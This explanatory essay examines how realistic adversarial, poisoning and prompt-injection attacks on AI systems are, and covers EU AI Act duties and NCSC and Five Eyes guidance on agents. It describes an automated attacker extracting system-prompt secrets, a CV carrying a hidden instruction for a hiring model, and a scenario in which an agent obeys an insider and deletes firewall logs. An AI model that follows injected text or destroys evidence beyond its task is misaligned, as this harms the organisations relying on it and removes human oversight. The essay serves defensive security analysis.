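Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from universities and industry argued in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023) that research on adversarial attacks had diverged from what attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to attack a real system. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among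 evidence that attackers much prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with a supplier's software.

This preference makes economic sense. An attacker who spends c on an attempt that has probability p of gaining B makes an average profit of pB − c. If a success is worth $10,000, a phishing campaign that costs $500 and works 30 per cent of the time earns $2,500 on average. An attack on the model that works 60 per cent of the time but needs $20,000 of expert labour loses $14,000 on average. The attacker will therefore choose phishing, even though it fails more often.

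Some targets also give attackers little feedback. Software that monitors a network for intruders doesn't answer outsiders' queries, so *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers simple, blind changes to network traffic the most practical attack on it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that many supposedly real-world attacks were carried out by academics without malice, or would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

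To find out how much access outsiders have, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work directly with AI models or their data (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). The survey's percentages include people who skipped some questions.

| What an outsider could do | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Get at the training data directly | 6.6% |
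| Obtain the model and submit inputs to it (white-box attack) | 4.1% |
| Submit inputs and see outputs without having the model (black-box attack) | 34.6% |

The researchers concluded that published threat models often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice. Most of the poisoning papers they considered assumed control of 10 to 30 per cent of the training data, which was rarely realistic. Most of the black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 per cent of respondents set their query limit in that range. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on systems that allow more, and including those systems raises the share to as much as 29 per cent.

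Limited access to training data does not rule out poisoning either. Almost half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned models that came from someone else, and those models could already contain a backdoor. For language models, the percentage of data an attacker controls may also be the wrong measure, because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to poison a model. The survey excluded people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about public chatbots, which any customer can query.

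Defenders of the research reply that it deliberately tests the worst case, because a company can't know how much its next attacker will know. Attackers can also use trial and error instead of gradients, as the Square attack does. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that someone trying to evade a malware detector could do the same.

Automation could also make the attack on the model much more profitable than phishing. If software cut the cost from $20,000 to $200, an average loss of $14,000 would become an average profit of $5,800. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, built an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from system prompts. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, it eventually broke every defence that relied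 on the model to protect itself. Only a filter with fixed rules, run in separate software, prevented every leak, in 15,000 attacks. Some of the researchers work for a company that sells tools to verify such defences, and a known secret is easier to filter than harmful advice, but the experiment shows that software can keep adapting an attack without a person directing each attempt.

The two sides disagree less than the slogan suggests. Jailbreaks and prompt injections usually need no gradients, so attacks on AI may still be common. Apruzzese's observation means only that attackers have not needed the most technical ones, and the evidence from incidents mostly supports this so far. The injections researchers have found on web pages are largely crude, and whoever attacked Cline used ordinary text.

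Investigating incidents with complete logs would be the best way to settle the rest. If investigators kept finding stolen passwords, misconfigured software and copied phrases, companies would do better to spend their money on conventional security. Traces of automated search, such as hundreds of failed variations followed by one that worked, would support the researchers who plan for the worst case, as would images or token strings that only an optimisation method could plausibly have produced. Pustozerova and colleagues consider precautions worthwhile even while such attacks are uncommon, because a compromised agent could do so much damage.

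### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names several of these attacks. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control:

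- data poisoning
- model poisoning, meaning manipulation of ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which here means any inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model

These duties were postponed this year and are not yet in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I).

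Suppose an employer uses a language model to sort job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV telling the model to approve it. This seems to fit Article 15's description of an input designed to make the model err, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection. A chatbot that writes political propaganda for a user would not normally count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply.

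Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum attack success rate. It asks the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but a system could do well on a benchmark with fixed attacks by resisting only those attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Existing standards may not make up for these shortcomings. One of the 15 industry participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) complained that current ISO standards do not address threats specific to AI, so the participant could not assure clients that suppliers' systems were secure.

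Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce those risks. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The testing duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement for high-risk systems doesn't affect it. It covers the models behind the leading chatbots, but it too does not specify how many attempts a model should withstand.

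The Act could also improve the evidence about incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026, even though the security requirements for those systems come later. The Act will also require organisations to keep logs for at least six months. That may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually, because the earliest entries could be gone before anyone notices. The Act does not specify that the logs must record tool calls or changes to memory.

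### Official guidance on prompt injection and agents

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to assume that some prompt injections will succeed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, one of the NCSC's technical directors, warns that the familiar comparison with SQL injection is dangerous. SQL injection has a complete fix, but prompt injection may never have one, because a language model doesn't separate instructions from data. The post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", a trusted assistant that someone with less authority can trick into using its powers on their behalf.

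The post recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. This is safe but restrictive, since the agent would need help from a person or a separate program to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The post also cautions against relying on filters that block known phrases, and suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

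On 1 May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad access. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs security updates can write to any file. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both, deleting the evidence. The agencies therefore recommend keeping agents away from the logs, requiring human approval for important decisions and allowing only tools from a checked list.

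The NCSC followed this on 20 August with interim advice on isolating agents and controlling their access, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

None of this advice is binding, and many organisations have yet to take its basic steps. According to IBM, 92 per cent of the organisations that reported a breach of their AI systems in the 2026 Ponemon study lacked proper controls on who or what could access those systems. That figure doesn't show how much the missing controls contributed to the breaches without the same figure for organisations that had no such breach.
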